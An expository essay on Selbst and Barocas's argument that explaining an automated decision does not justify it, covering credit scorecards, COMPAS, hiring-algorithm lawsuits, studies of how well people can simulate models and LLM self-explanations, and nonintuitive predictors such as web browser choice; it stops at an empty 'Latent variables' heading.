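# Inscrutable and Nonintuitive Algorithms: Selbst and Barocas on Why Explaining an Automated Decision Does Not Justify It

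## Automated decisions and the argument in outline

Lenders, employers and public agencies use computer models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit, and the people they turn down often want an explanation. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), an article in the Fordham Law Review, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas conclude that a person can learn from a description of a model's rules how a decision was made and still not know whether anyone should be using those rules. Many of their examples come from consumer credit, where lenders have long relied on statistical scores.

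### Points and a cutoff

Before credit scores, loan officers read and judged each application. Their experience differed, so they looked at different facts and weighed them differently. Lenders often also set requirements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and might turn down an applicant who failed one without looking at the rest of the file. Credit scoring began in the late 1950s at large retail stores and finance companies. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest US banks, finance companies and card issuers used it, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007).

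Whoever builds the score picks a small number of facts about borrowers, divides each into ranges and assigns points to each range. An applicant's score is the sum of the points, and the lender chooses the lowest score it will accept. The scorecard below is invented and uses only three facts, while a typical real one uses eight to fifteen.

| Fact about the applicant | Range | Points |
|---|---|---|
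| Share of credit limit in use | below 50% | 60 |
| | 50% to 90% | 35 |
| | above 90% | 10 |
| Bankruptcy on record | no | 50 |
| | yes | 0 |
| Time in current job | two years or more | 30 |
| | under two years | 15 |

If the cutoff is 100, an applicant who uses 60 percent of her credit limit, has no bankruptcy and has held her job for five years scores 35 + 50 + 30 = 115 and gets the loan. Another applicant, who also has no bankruptcy but uses 95 percent of his limit and started his job last year, scores 10 + 50 + 15 = 75 and does not. He would reach 125, even with the new job, if he used less than half his limit. Strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another, which a system of hurdles does not allow. Anyone who has the card can check the result by hand.

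The points themselves come from statistics. An analyst takes a sample of old accounts, some of which the borrowers repaid and some of which they did not, and estimates how strongly each range goes with repayment. (A traditional rule of thumb asks for at least 1,500 bad accounts in the sample.) The usual method, logistic regression, treats the logarithm of the odds of repayment as a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{repayment})}{P(\text{default})} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

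Each $x$ is 1 if the applicant falls into a given range and 0 if not, and each $b$ is a weight that the analyst estimates from the old accounts. Rescaling the weights gives the points on the card. The resulting scores sort borrowers by risk. According to Fair Isaac, the company behind the widely used FICO score, about 40 percent of new accounts went seriously bad among people who scored below 520, compared with fewer than 1 percent among people who scored 760 or above.

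### Finding the rule in past cases

The traditional score already drew its weights from past cases, and machine learning goes further in the same direction. A programmer supplies a large set of examples and a general method for finding patterns, and the method produces the rule. The builder of a scorecard uses only a few facts, divides them into ranges and checks that each one's relationship to repayment looks reasonable. A machine-learning method can use far more facts and can let the weight of one depend on the values of others. For instance, a short time in a job might matter a great deal for people close to their credit limit and hardly at all for everyone else. The card above cannot capture this because it gives the same 15 points to every applicant with a new job.

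Four terms recur below, and one loan example illustrates them all. Suppose a lender has records of 100,000 old loans and wants to know which of today's applicants are likely to repay. It must first choose the outcome to predict, called the **target variable**, which here might be default within two years. Barocas notes in his lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016) that the analyst has to translate a practical problem into a question about the value of some variable, and that the right translation is often unclear. For example, a lender that wants to minimize losses may predict default, while one that wants to maximize profit may predict the expected profit from each applicant, and these predictions could rank the same people differently.

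The **features** are the facts that go in, such as income, length of employment and number of late payments. The **training data** are the old records, each with its features and known outcome. The **model** is the rule that comes out. The lender would normally hold back some of the old records to test the model's predictions. It can then enter a new applicant's features and get back a number, such as a 7 percent chance of default. The lender may apply a cutoff to that number or pass it to a loan officer.

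*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes two other kinds of automated decision. An agency may program its existing eligibility rules for a benefit, so that the computer only applies rules people wrote. Or a school may train software on essays that teachers have graded, so that it reproduces the teachers' marks. The loan model's rule comes from repayment histories, not from a written policy or a loan officer's judgment. Selbst and Barocas mainly have this sort of rule in mind.

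### Automated decisions in 2026

Examples of automated decisions are now as easy to find in hiring as in credit. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported on a LinkedIn survey in which 93 percent of recruiting professionals said they were increasing their use of AI in 2026.

One company in this market, Eightfold AI, sells tools that rank job candidates, and its customers include Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Job seekers sued it in January 2026. They allege that Eightfold uses its own large language model to collect information about applicants and turn it into profiles and rankings, according to ClassAction.org's *Lawsuit Claims Eightfold AI Unlawfully Collects Job Applicants’ Data*. They also say the system scores people from zero to five and screens out low scorers before a person sees their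 applications. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs do not allege bias. They are suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 US law that lets people see the reports credit bureaus compile on them and dispute errors, and they want the same rights over rankings of job applicants. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

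The plaintiffs in a separate suit, Mobley v. Workday, allege that Workday's screening tools disproportionately reject applicants by race, age and disability, according to the law firm Duane Morris. In June 2026 a federal judge in California let their claims under the state's employment discrimination statute go forward but granted other parts of Workday's motion to dismiss, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The judge did not decide in that order whether the allegations are true.

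Automated decisions can also affect people who already have a job. In 2026 the California Legislature passed a bill, the "No Robo Bosses Act", to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

Selbst and Barocas wrote before large language models came into common use. They concentrated on models that used features experts had picked by hand, such as length of employment, because lenders and similar institutions mostly used models of that kind. A language model can process the whole text of a résumé without anyone picking features first.

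### The authors and their earlier article

Selbst designed circuits as an electrical engineer before he went to law school. Barocas earned a doctorate in media, culture and communication and then studied data mining, the search for useful patterns in large datasets, partly by working with data miners. When the 2018 article came out, Selbst was a postdoctoral scholar at the Data & Society Research Institute and Barocas was an assistant professor of information science at Cornell. Selbst later joined the law faculty at UCLA, and Barocas joined Microsoft Research.

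Selbst and Barocas had already written an influential article together. *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, first posted in 2014 and published in the California Law Review in 2016, concerns employers who use data mining to choose staff. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination on a protected ground such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. The article focuses mainly on disparate impact because Selbst and Barocas thought data mining would discriminate by accident more often than by design.

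In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), prepared jointly for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, they explain in plain language how this can happen. An employer who wants "good" employees has to define good as something measurable, called the target variable, and some definitions will exclude more members of a protected group than others. The training data may reflect past prejudice. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will tend to do the same. Some groups may hardly appear in the records, so the model misses what predicts success among them. The features may also be too coarse. A university's reputation, for example, can hide wide variation in skill among people who never attended a famous one.

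Accurate models can cause harm too. The company Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of how soon an employee would quit. Because American cities are segregated, distance can also be a good guide to race. Evolv left it out of its predictions, but other companies kept it in.

Barocas and Selbst were pessimistic about the law in their 2016 article. Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, allows an employer to defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it predicts job performance, and data mining is designed to find predictors. They also observed that when a model discriminates unintentionally, the source of the problem can be unusually hard to identify or to explain to a court, and they made explanation the subject of their next article.

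### The argument of the 2018 article

Selbst and Barocas posted a first version in March 2018. Their argument runs as follows.

An automated decision can be hard to understand for any of four reasons: secrecy, a lack of specialized knowledge, inscrutability and nonintuitiveness. Inscrutable rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that a person cannot follow them even after disclosure. Nonintuitive rules can be read, but they rest on relationships that a person cannot reason about intuitively. Secrecy and the need for expertise are common wherever institutions make decisions, while inscrutability and nonintuitiveness set machine learning apart. Legal and technical work has focused almost entirely on inscrutability, by requiring or producing descriptions of what a model does. A description does not show that the rules are justified, so people usually rely on intuition and ask whether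 the rules make sense to them. Intuition works for rules that are plainly good or plainly bad, but it gives little help with strange ones, and much of the value of machine learning lies in patterns that nobody would have guessed. For those cases, Selbst and Barocas propose that developers document how and why they built a system, and that outsiders have some way to access that record.

The loan example shows that inscrutability and nonintuitiveness are separate obstacles. A lender could keep nothing secret and publish its entire model, but if the model had 2,000 features whose effects all depended on one another, no applicant could work through the rules. A competitor's model might have a single rule, that people who apply before noon are better risks. Every applicant can understand that rule, but rereading it will not help them judge whether it is a sound or fair reason to refuse someone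 a loan.

Selbst and Barocas still see value in explanation. They hold that people must understand a model before they can judge it, and that intuition remains a useful check, but they dispute the expectation that explanation will be enough. They test that expectation mainly against two US credit statutes, which require lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to information about the logic of certain automated decisions.

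Selbst and Barocas write about the private sector and leave government decisions to others. Due process, a constitutional duty, requires a government to follow fair procedures, including notice and a chance to be heard, before it deprives a person of a protected interest. Private companies have no equivalent general duty. As *When is automated decision making legitimate?* notes, they are often free to decide for poor reasons or for none, so an applicant rejected by a lender or employer usually has a right to an explanation only if a specific statute grants one.

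## Secrecy, specialized knowledge and inscrutability

Selbst and Barocas adapted their list of obstacles from the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three forms of opacity in a 2016 article, *How the Machine "Thinks"*. The first arises because companies and governments hide how their systems work, and the second because most people cannot read computer code. The third arises because machine learning combines so many variables, in such unfamiliar ways, that its workings do not fit human reasoning even when they are fully visible. Selbst and Barocas keep the first two largely unchanged but divide the third into inscrutability and nonintuitiveness.

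Selbst and Barocas distinguish secrecy, specialized knowledge and inscrutability because critics had been using words like "secret", "opaque" and "black box" interchangeably, and a law that fixes one of these problems may not fix the others. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that a lender has removed one and ask what an applicant still could not do.

### Secrecy

People may not know that a scoring system exists, or they may know about it but have no way to learn how it works. People objected to hidden systems decades before the current worry about algorithms. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare drew up a Code of Fair Information Practices, which ruled out secret systems of personal records and became the basis of most later privacy laws. Consumers are still unaware of many commercial scores, often because the companies that produce them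 sell to other businesses and never deal with the people they score. The job seekers suing Eightfold make this kind of complaint.

More often, people know that a score exists but not how it works. An applicant may know that a bank uses a credit score without knowing which facts affect it or by how much. Companies have two main reasons for not disclosing these details.

Trade-secret law protects a method only if its owner takes steps to keep it confidential. A lender that publishes its scorecard loses that protection, so the law gives lenders a reason to keep their scorecards secret. (European courts have since had to weigh companies' interest in secrecy against people's right to information about their credit scores.) Selbst and Barocas accept that a company may have a fair claim to secrecy if it has invested heavily in a method. But it would have an equally fair claim if experienced loan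 officers had worked out its lending rules by hand over ten years. Machine learning would be a special case only if it required more investment, or gave a bigger competitive advantage, than other ways of making rules.

Companies also worry about gaming, in which people try to get a better result by changing the facts a system uses. On the scorecard above, an applicant who uses less than half of her credit limit gets 60 points, and one who uses slightly more than half gets 35. An applicant who knew this could borrow from a relative, pay down her balance for the week when the lender checks it, and then run it up again. Her score would improve although she was no more likely to repay. But if she paid off the debt for good, her score would rise because the risk had fallen, and Selbst and Barocas doubt that "gaming" is the right word for that. Some facts, such as a past bankruptcy, are hard to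 manipulate. Any fixed rule invites gaming, whether a person or a machine produced it, and Selbst and Barocas think there is no general answer to whether machine-learned rules are easier to game than others.

Disclosure would let an applicant check a scorecard by hand, but not the model in the earlier example, which has 2,000 interdependent features.

### The COMPAS objection

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) give reasons in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* to think that secrecy is the more urgent problem in practice. They examine COMPAS, a score that courts and parole boards across the United States use to estimate whether a person will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, does not publish the full formula, but in State v. Loomis (2016) Wisconsin's highest court still allowed judges to consider the score at sentencing.

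Rudin and colleagues criticize COMPAS both for being complicated, because it draws on up to 137 questionnaire answers, and for being proprietary, so that nobody outside the company can recompute a score. If clerks get only 1 percent of entries wrong, and the errors are independent, about three in four forms with 137 entries will contain at least one error. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, noticed an error on his COMPAS form only after the parole board had turned him down. He could not get the decision changed because, without knowing how COMPAS calculated scores, he had no way to show that the error had affected his.

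Secrecy can also mislead researchers. Northpointe's documentation describes the COMPAS raw score as a weighted sum of several subscales, the person's current age and their age at first arrest. Rudin and colleagues tested this description on records from Broward County, Florida. At most ages, the records include someone with no criminal history who was first arrested at that age, and that person should have roughly the lowest raw score possible for the age. Plotted against age, these lowest scores form a curve, but the documented formula would produce a straight line. The news organization ProPublica had earlier reported racial bias in COMPAS, based partly on a statistical analysis that sorted defendants into three broad age bands. Rudin and colleagues argue that this treatment of age was wrong and undermines the analysis. They cannot confirm their own reconstruction of the formula, because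 only Northpointe has the original.

Selbst and Barocas have a partial answer to this. As Rudin and colleagues themselves stress, COMPAS did not come out of machine learning. It was based on years of theoretical and empirical work in sociology. Its secrecy is therefore good evidence that secrecy is not peculiar to machine learning. Whether a problem is distinctive to machine learning is a separate question from how much harm it does.

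For Rodríguez, though, only the question of harm mattered. If Northpointe had published a formula like the one in its documentation, a person with a calculator could have corrected the wrong entry and seen how much the score changed. Secrecy was nearly the only obstacle in his case. Disclosure also has to come first, because outsiders cannot tell whether a model is simple or hopelessly complex until the company discloses it. So the objection seems right about which problem regulators should tackle first, but it doesn't settle how many models would still baffle people after full disclosure.

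### Source code and the people who can read it

Campaigners for accountability have often asked for source code, the instructions that programmers write. A draft bill in New York City focused on disclosing it, but the version that passed only set up a task force to consider different approaches. Few loan applicants can read code, and Selbst and Barocas add that even some training in programming might not be enough to understand it.

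With machine learning, the code may show an applicant how the lender searched for a decision rule without containing the rule, because the rule comes from past cases. Two lenders could run identical logistic regression code on different loan records and get quite different weights.

Selbst and Barocas quote Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, on the reasoning behind many calls for transparency. Observing a system is supposed to give people insight, and through it the knowledge they need to hold the system to account. This works only if the observers already know enough to recognize what is important in what they see.

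Selbst and Barocas do not think this problem is unique to algorithms. Patients need doctors to read their scans, and many taxpayers need accountants. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) describe a defense attorney who wants to verify a client's risk score and argue about how it would change if the facts were slightly different. The attorney could hire a statistician. A rejected loan applicant can seldom afford one, but a regulator or a consumer group could pay one expert to examine a model for everyone the lender turned down.

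Rewriting the rule in simpler terms is an easier option, but the simpler version may misrepresent the original. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) describes a study that reduced mathematical formulas for financial decisions in stages to short rules, scorecards and simple tallies. The 36 respondents found the simpler versions easier, although the version they preferred for practical use varied with their professional background. However, a simplified rule could sort cases well without faithfully reproducing the original formula, so a reader could understand it perfectly and still be wrong about how the lender's actual model would treat her.

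Even if the applicant has the real model and a statistician to help her read it, the statistician may not be able to follow it either. Selbst and Barocas call this inscrutability.

### What makes rules too complex to follow

Selbst and Barocas define inscrutable rules as "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection and resist comprehension". Bureaucracies wrote convoluted rules long before computers, but machine learning can produce far more complex ones, partly because no official has to think of each rule and write it down. To make the idea more precise, they list four mathematical properties that affect how hard a model is to understand: linearity, monotonicity, continuity and dimensionality.

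A model is linear in a feature $x$ if each extra unit of $x$ changes the output by the same amount:

$$f(x) = a + bx, \qquad f(x+1) - f(x) = b$$

If every additional thousand dollars of income adds 2 points to a score, anyone who has seen the effect at an income of 30,000 dollars knows the effect at 90,000. A nonlinear rule can be just as short, but its results can be much harder to predict. Selbst and Barocas refer to the folktale *One Grain of Rice*, in which a girl asks a raja for a single grain of rice, to be doubled each day. The rule is $f(n) = 2^{n-1}$ for day $n$, which gives 536,870,912 grains on day 30, a figure that few people would guess.

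A model is monotonic in a feature if the output never reverses direction as the feature increases. For a rising relationship,

$$x_1 < x_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_1) \le f(x_2)$$

and for a falling one the second inequality points the other way. The function $f(x) = 10x - x^2$ breaks this rule between 0 and 10. It climbs from 0 to 25 as $x$ goes from 0 to 5, and then drops back to 0. A person who has learned that more of $x$ helps when $x$ is 3 will make the wrong prediction when $x$ is 8.

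A model is continuous if small changes in a feature never produce a sudden jump in the output. In symbols, for every value $a$,

$$\lim_{x \to a} f(x) = f(a)$$

The scorecard above fails this test because the points drop suddenly at half of the credit limit. The card is still easy to follow, so a jump alone does not make a model inscrutable. But with a jump, a person can no longer reason in small steps and has to know where the jumps are.

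Dimensionality is the number of variables, or features, in the model, written as $n$ in $f(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$. A person can plot one feature against the output and add a second feature with a third axis, but no ordinary graph shows the whole of a model with more than two features.

High dimensionality does the most damage when features interact, as in the earlier case of a new job that matters mainly for people close to their credit limit. Let $s$ be 1 for an applicant who has just started a job and 0 otherwise, and let $h$ be 1 for an applicant close to her credit limit and 0 otherwise. A lender's model might estimate the risk of default, in percent, as

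$$f(s,h) = 5 + s + 10h + 8sh$$

A new job adds 1 percentage point to the risk of somebody well below her limit, taking it from 5% to 6%. It adds 9 points for somebody close to her limit, taking the risk from 15% to 24%. The last term, $8sh$, makes the effect of a new job depend on how close the person is to her limit.

With $n$ features, the number of pairs that might interact in this way is

$$\binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

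Five features form 10 pairs, and 500 features form 124,750. At one minute per pair, an analyst working eight hours a day would need about 260 days to examine the larger set. Interactions can also involve three features, and 500 features form more than 20 million triples.

A large model is much less of a problem if its features don't interact. If a model adds up the separate effects of 500 features, an applicant can look up any one of them and ignore the other 499. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model decomposable if people can analyze its parts independently, and simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect the whole model at once and calculate its output. The 500-feature sum is decomposable, but few people could take in all of it at once. Of the three words in Selbst and Barocas's definition, "interdependent" therefore seems to matter most.

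### A scorecard from 1980

Selbst and Barocas take a real example of complex rules from Winnie Taylor, a legal scholar who studied credit scoring in 1980. One creditor's system awarded points for how long an applicant had lived at their present address, as follows.

| Time at present address | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1 year 6 months to 3 years 5 months | 27 |
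| 3 years 6 months to 7 years 5 months | fewer than 39 |
| From 7 years 6 months | 39 again |

An applicant with 61 points from the rest of the form would need 39 points for time at her current address to reach the 100 required for credit. Five months after moving in, she would get those 39 points and be approved. If she waited another month, her score would be 91 and the creditor would refuse her, though only her time at the address had changed. A year after that, her score would be 88, and it would not reach 100 again until she had lived there for seven and a half years.

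The points for length of residence fell over the first few years and then rose, with jumps at the boundaries between ranges, so the creditor could not truthfully say just that longer residence helps or that it hurts. Residence was also only one of several features in the system. Selbst and Barocas conclude that a simple explanation would leave something out, while a complete one would probably overwhelm the applicant.

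That conclusion is more convincing for the whole system than for this part of it. Anyone can find her own row in the table and read off her points. An applicant who knows two of the rows cannot infer the rest, but the table is still far from incomprehensible. Even ten such tables would be manageable if the creditor only added the results together. Most readers will find it strange that newcomers do better than people who have stayed for two years, and simplification would not explain why. Selbst and Barocas also note that modern credit models seem to avoid this sort of complexity, probably because US credit law requires lenders to give reasons.

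### Can people predict what a model will do?

According to Selbst and Barocas, linearity and the other properties matter because they affect how easily a person can run the model in her head. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls this ability simulatability. It is complete if she can work out the right output for any input, and partial if she knows only how certain features affect the result. Selbst and Barocas call this a "remarkably flat and functional definition of understanding". Somebody could memorize Taylor's residence table and predict every score without knowing why the points are assigned as they are. But they regard simulatability as a minimum, and consider a model inscrutable once it is too complex for people to simulate.

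Simulatability has the advantage that researchers can test it. Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analyzed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had really tried. Each participant saw three models: a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes/no questions; a logistic regression, laid out as a worksheet with blanks for multiplying and adding; and a small neural network, which feeds the results of several such sums into further sums and used one worksheet page per layer. Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for a given input. They then said what the answer would be after a small change to the input, without fresh blanks to fill in. A guess would be right half the time.

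| Share of participants who were right | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Slightly changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

For the neural network, the result on the changed input was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The models were tiny, with between two and five features, and the network had a single hidden layer of three units. The researchers dropped a planned set with ten features because pilot participants took too long, but some people still spent more than half an hour on a network.

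Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a model needed to reach an answer, where an operation is a comparison, an arithmetic step or the retrieval of a value. In one example, a decision tree needed 17 operations for an answer five levels down and 32 for one ten levels down. People took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy clearly fell with the count for decision trees but showed no clear trend for the other two kinds of model. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggests a limit of about 100 operations. Since only networks were that large, the study cannot separate the effect of size from that of model type. It also partly measures how well people do arithmetic on a worksheet, and a person can fill in every blank correctly without gaining any intuition about the model.

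Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, came closer to testing disclosure itself. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The experiments varied whether the model had two features or eight, and whether people could see its weights. Every version made the same predictions, so any difference in people's answers had to come from the presentation.

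People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But in a later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst, behind those who saw none. This was a linear model with no interactions, one of the least inscrutable kinds of statistical model. People who could see the weights were also less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced an odd apartment, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The difference nearly vanished when the researchers pointed out which apartments were unusual, so the numbers had probably distracted people from noticing. Disclosure can apparently make a model harder to predict even with only eight features, at least for laypeople with little time.

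More selective information does not reliably solve this. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which draws on more than 2,100 responses, found that LIME, a method that approximates a complex model around a single case, helped people predict a model's output on tabular data. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw explanations that highlighted the parts of an input that supposedly influenced a model's output. Moderately incorrect explanations made participants' predictions worse, and more serious errors made little further difference. Even fully correct explanations did not ensure that people predicted the output well.

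A large recent experiment is more encouraging, but it raises a difficulty for the definition of inscrutability. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed each of 1,250 people a feed of political social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining how the algorithm worked. After practicing with feedback, participants had to predict which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. The researchers expected people to succeed only if the algorithm ranked posts by a single idea that comes readily to mind and whose definition in the algorithm matches the person's own.

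Participants were right 85 percent of the time when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance, when it did not. The algorithm's complexity mattered very little. Participants did well with algorithms that used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to rate how factual or well written a post was, but badly with a much simpler one that ranked posts by the share of commas in their punctuation.

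Selbst and Barocas describe inscrutable rules as rules that resist comprehension and inscrutable models as models that people cannot simulate, and they treat the two descriptions as equivalent. GPT-4o fits only the first, because no person could trace how it arrives at a rating, yet people can simulate it. Prediction may also be too weak a test of understanding. In the same experiment, 8 percent of participants predicted at least 80 percent of the rankings correctly while holding a largely or wholly mistaken theory of the algorithm. For example, people who thought that a feed favored retweets could do well even if it ranked posts only by likes, because popular posts tend to have plenty of both.

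This encouraging finding may not apply well to lending. People share a rough idea of what a well-written post looks like, so they can predict the algorithm's output by judging the post themselves. They have no comparable sense of who will default on a loan. A model that predicts default from hundreds of interacting features seems more like the experiment's algorithms that combined several unrelated measures, which participants could hardly predict at all.

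### Features without human meaning

Most of these tests give people inputs that they can name. Selbst and Barocas mention in a footnote that inscrutability is broader than a failure of simulation, because a model may use features that mean nothing to a person. The usual example is image recognition. A system that learns to identify cats in photographs also learns which features to use. Some are recognizable, such as the edges that separate an animal from its background, but others may have no equivalent in human thought. Even a short rule would be useless to a reader who had no words for the features it referred to.

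Selbst and Barocas set this problem aside because they were concerned with models built on hand-picked features. That assumption suits a scorecard as well today as it did in 2018, but it doesn't suit a language model that evaluates a résumé. Such a model breaks the text into fragments, represents each fragment as a long list of numbers, and recalculates those numbers through many layers. Information about how long the applicant held her last job may be spread across many of these numbers, without any one of them representing it. Researchers try to break this activity down into parts they can label, but the labels are their own interpretations and don't give an applicant a list of facts to check. If the plaintiffs are right about how Eightfold scores job candidates, the problem in the footnote now affects the kind of decision the article is about.

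People can, however, ask a language model to explain its answer in words. Several 2026 studies tested whether these self-explanations help people predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes/no general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw a question and a model's answer, both with and without its explanation, and guessed how the model would answer an altered version of the question. For example, a question about whether all birds fly might become one about whether some birds do.

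The explanations improved the guesses of both human participants and language models doing the same task. The weaker language model gained about 30 percentage points in accuracy. The stronger one gained only about 15 because it could already predict many of the answers without help. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports that self-explanations help observers predict the behavior of leading models across seven subject areas.

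*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit. Five language models of different strengths tried to predict the behavior of two versions of Qwen, a Chinese language model, and Qwen's explanations did not help them. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones, because their confident, specific statements about what would change the answer were often wrong. The researchers suggest that the positive result may differ from theirs because the tasks were different. No people took part in that comparison, so it is uncertain whether the explanations would have misled human readers in the same way.

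Even a helpful self-explanation does not show an applicant which features the model used. A job seeker might use it to predict that her résumé will score four out of five without knowing which facts produced that score.

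## Nonintuitiveness

Suppose a job seeker learns that the web browser she used to apply lowered her score. She can understand the rule at once and predict its effect on anyone she knows, but she still has no idea what a browser has to do with the job. Selbst and Barocas call a rule like this nonintuitive.

In a footnote, Selbst and Barocas define a nonintuitive phenomenon as one "about which intuitive reasoning is not possible". They avoid the more familiar word "unintuitive" because it describes a result that people would not expect but would easily understand once someone explained it, and "counterintuitive" because it describes the opposite of what people expect.

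Credit offers examples of both unintuitive and counterintuitive relationships. Online shoppers with numbers in their email addresses are more likely not to pay. This link is unintuitive because few people would guess it, though it makes sense if fraudsters create addresses in bulk by adding consecutive numbers to the same string. Taylor's residence table is counterintuitive because applicants lose points by staying longer in their first years at an address. A reader who expected the reverse can ask the creditor whether a mistake or an odd sample explains it. The job seeker has no such expectation to start from, since it would have seemed just as strange if her browser had raised her score.

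Which category a relationship falls into depends on the person considering it. A fraud investigator might find the relevance of numbers in email addresses obvious. A true explanation can also make a nonintuitive relationship merely unintuitive.

### Can an inscrutable model be intuitive?

Inscrutability and nonintuitiveness can be combined in four ways:

| | Intuitive relationships | Nonintuitive relationships |
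|---|---|---|
| **People can follow the rules** | The scorecard based on credit use, bankruptcy and time in a job | A single rule that favors people who apply before noon |
| **People cannot follow the rules** | Disputed: a health model with 1,000 plausible measures | A model that predicts default from thousands of interacting details of web browsing |

Selbst and Barocas suggest that no model can be both inscrutable and intuitive, writing that "there can be nothing intuitive about a model that resists all interrogation". One test of this claim is a hypothetical hospital model that estimates the risk of a heart attack from 1,000 measures, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, all of which a cardiologist considers relevant. Nobody could calculate the result in their head, so the model is inscrutable by the standard of simulatability.

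If the model only adds up separate effects, the cardiologist can check each one against what she knows about hearts. She could find every part intuitive and still be unable to simulate the whole model.

Interactions make her task much harder, because plausible features can be related in implausible ways. For example, the model might treat high cholesterol as dangerous only in patients with low sodium and a slow pulse. All three measures are plausible predictors, but she may have no intuition about the combination.

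In a middle case, the developer could force the model never to lower its estimate as blood pressure rises, whatever the other measures are. The cardiologist could rely on that even if she could not trace a single calculation. So the claim that a model resists all interrogation if people cannot simulate it seems right when the model's features interact freely, but too strong as a claim about every such model.

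### Shoes, fruit and web browsers

Selbst and Barocas borrow two examples from a 2012 article by the legal scholar Paul Ohm. He imagined marketers who know which style of shoe to advertise to people based on the fruit they most often eat for breakfast, and police who can tell which group in a park is most likely to cause trouble based on its members' hair or how far apart they walk.

Suppose a retailer advertises hiking boots to people who eat grapefruit and sandals to people who eat bananas, and year after year sells more shoes this way than with random advertising. The link is then probably not a coincidence, and anyone can apply the rule, but it is unclear why it works. Grapefruit eaters may be older, live in colder places, or pay more attention to health advice. Each explanation would account for the same sales, but each leads to a different prediction about whether the rule would work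 in another country.

This hardly matters to the retailer, because a mistake wastes one advertisement. The police could have equally good statistics, but their mistakes would mean stopping people who had done nothing except walk far apart.

The browser rule, unlike Ohm's made-up examples, comes from real data. Cornerstone OnDemand, a company that sells recruitment software, analyzed about 50,000 people who took its 45-minute online job assessment and then got customer-service or sales jobs. According to Government Executive's *People Who Use Firefox or Chrome Are Better Employees* (2015), those who took the test in Firefox or Chrome stayed in their jobs about 15 percent longer than those who used Safari or Internet Explorer, and they performed better. The company said its clients did not consider browsers when hiring, because applicants would find that too intrusive.

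Michael Housman, who led the analysis, had expected a more ordinary predictor to work. Grant, in *What Your Web Browser Says About You*, reports that Housman thought people with a history of changing jobs would quit sooner. In fact, employees who had held five jobs in five years were no more likely to leave than those who had stayed in one. Housman then tried the browser on a whim. Firefox and Chrome users turned out to be 19 percent less likely to miss work, and after 90 days their customers were as satisfied as other employees' customers were after 120. (Grant gives the number of employees as over 30,000.)

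Housman's explanation came after the finding. He said on Freakonomics Radio that "We don't know where the causality is", and that clients should not respond by making their staff install Firefox, according to The Billfold's *The Subtle Economics of Facebook, Google, Firefox, and Chrome* (2015). His personal view was that Internet Explorer and Safari came with the computer, so people who used another browser had actively chosen to look for something better. He sounds more certain in Matthew Syed's *Diverse Thinking Is Key to Surviving the Future Skills Crisis*, which quotes him as saying "It took us a while to figure it out".

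Grant first guessed that Firefox and Chrome users were better with computers, and he asked Housman to check. The employees had all taken a test of typing and computer knowledge. Firefox and Chrome users did not score significantly higher, and the link persisted after Housman accounted for the scores. Grant then attributes the difference to initiative. In his account, people who replaced the default browser also found new ways to help customers and fixed problems at work instead of quitting. He reports no test of this explanation.

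Researchers could test this explanation on applicants who took the assessment on a library computer, where someone else had chosen the browser. If initiative explains the link, the link should disappear among these applicants. Without such evidence, the main reason to believe the explanation is that it sounds right, and the opposite result would also have been easy to explain. If users of the default browser had stayed longer, someone could have said that people who accept what they are given are more content and less likely to quit.

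### Latent variables

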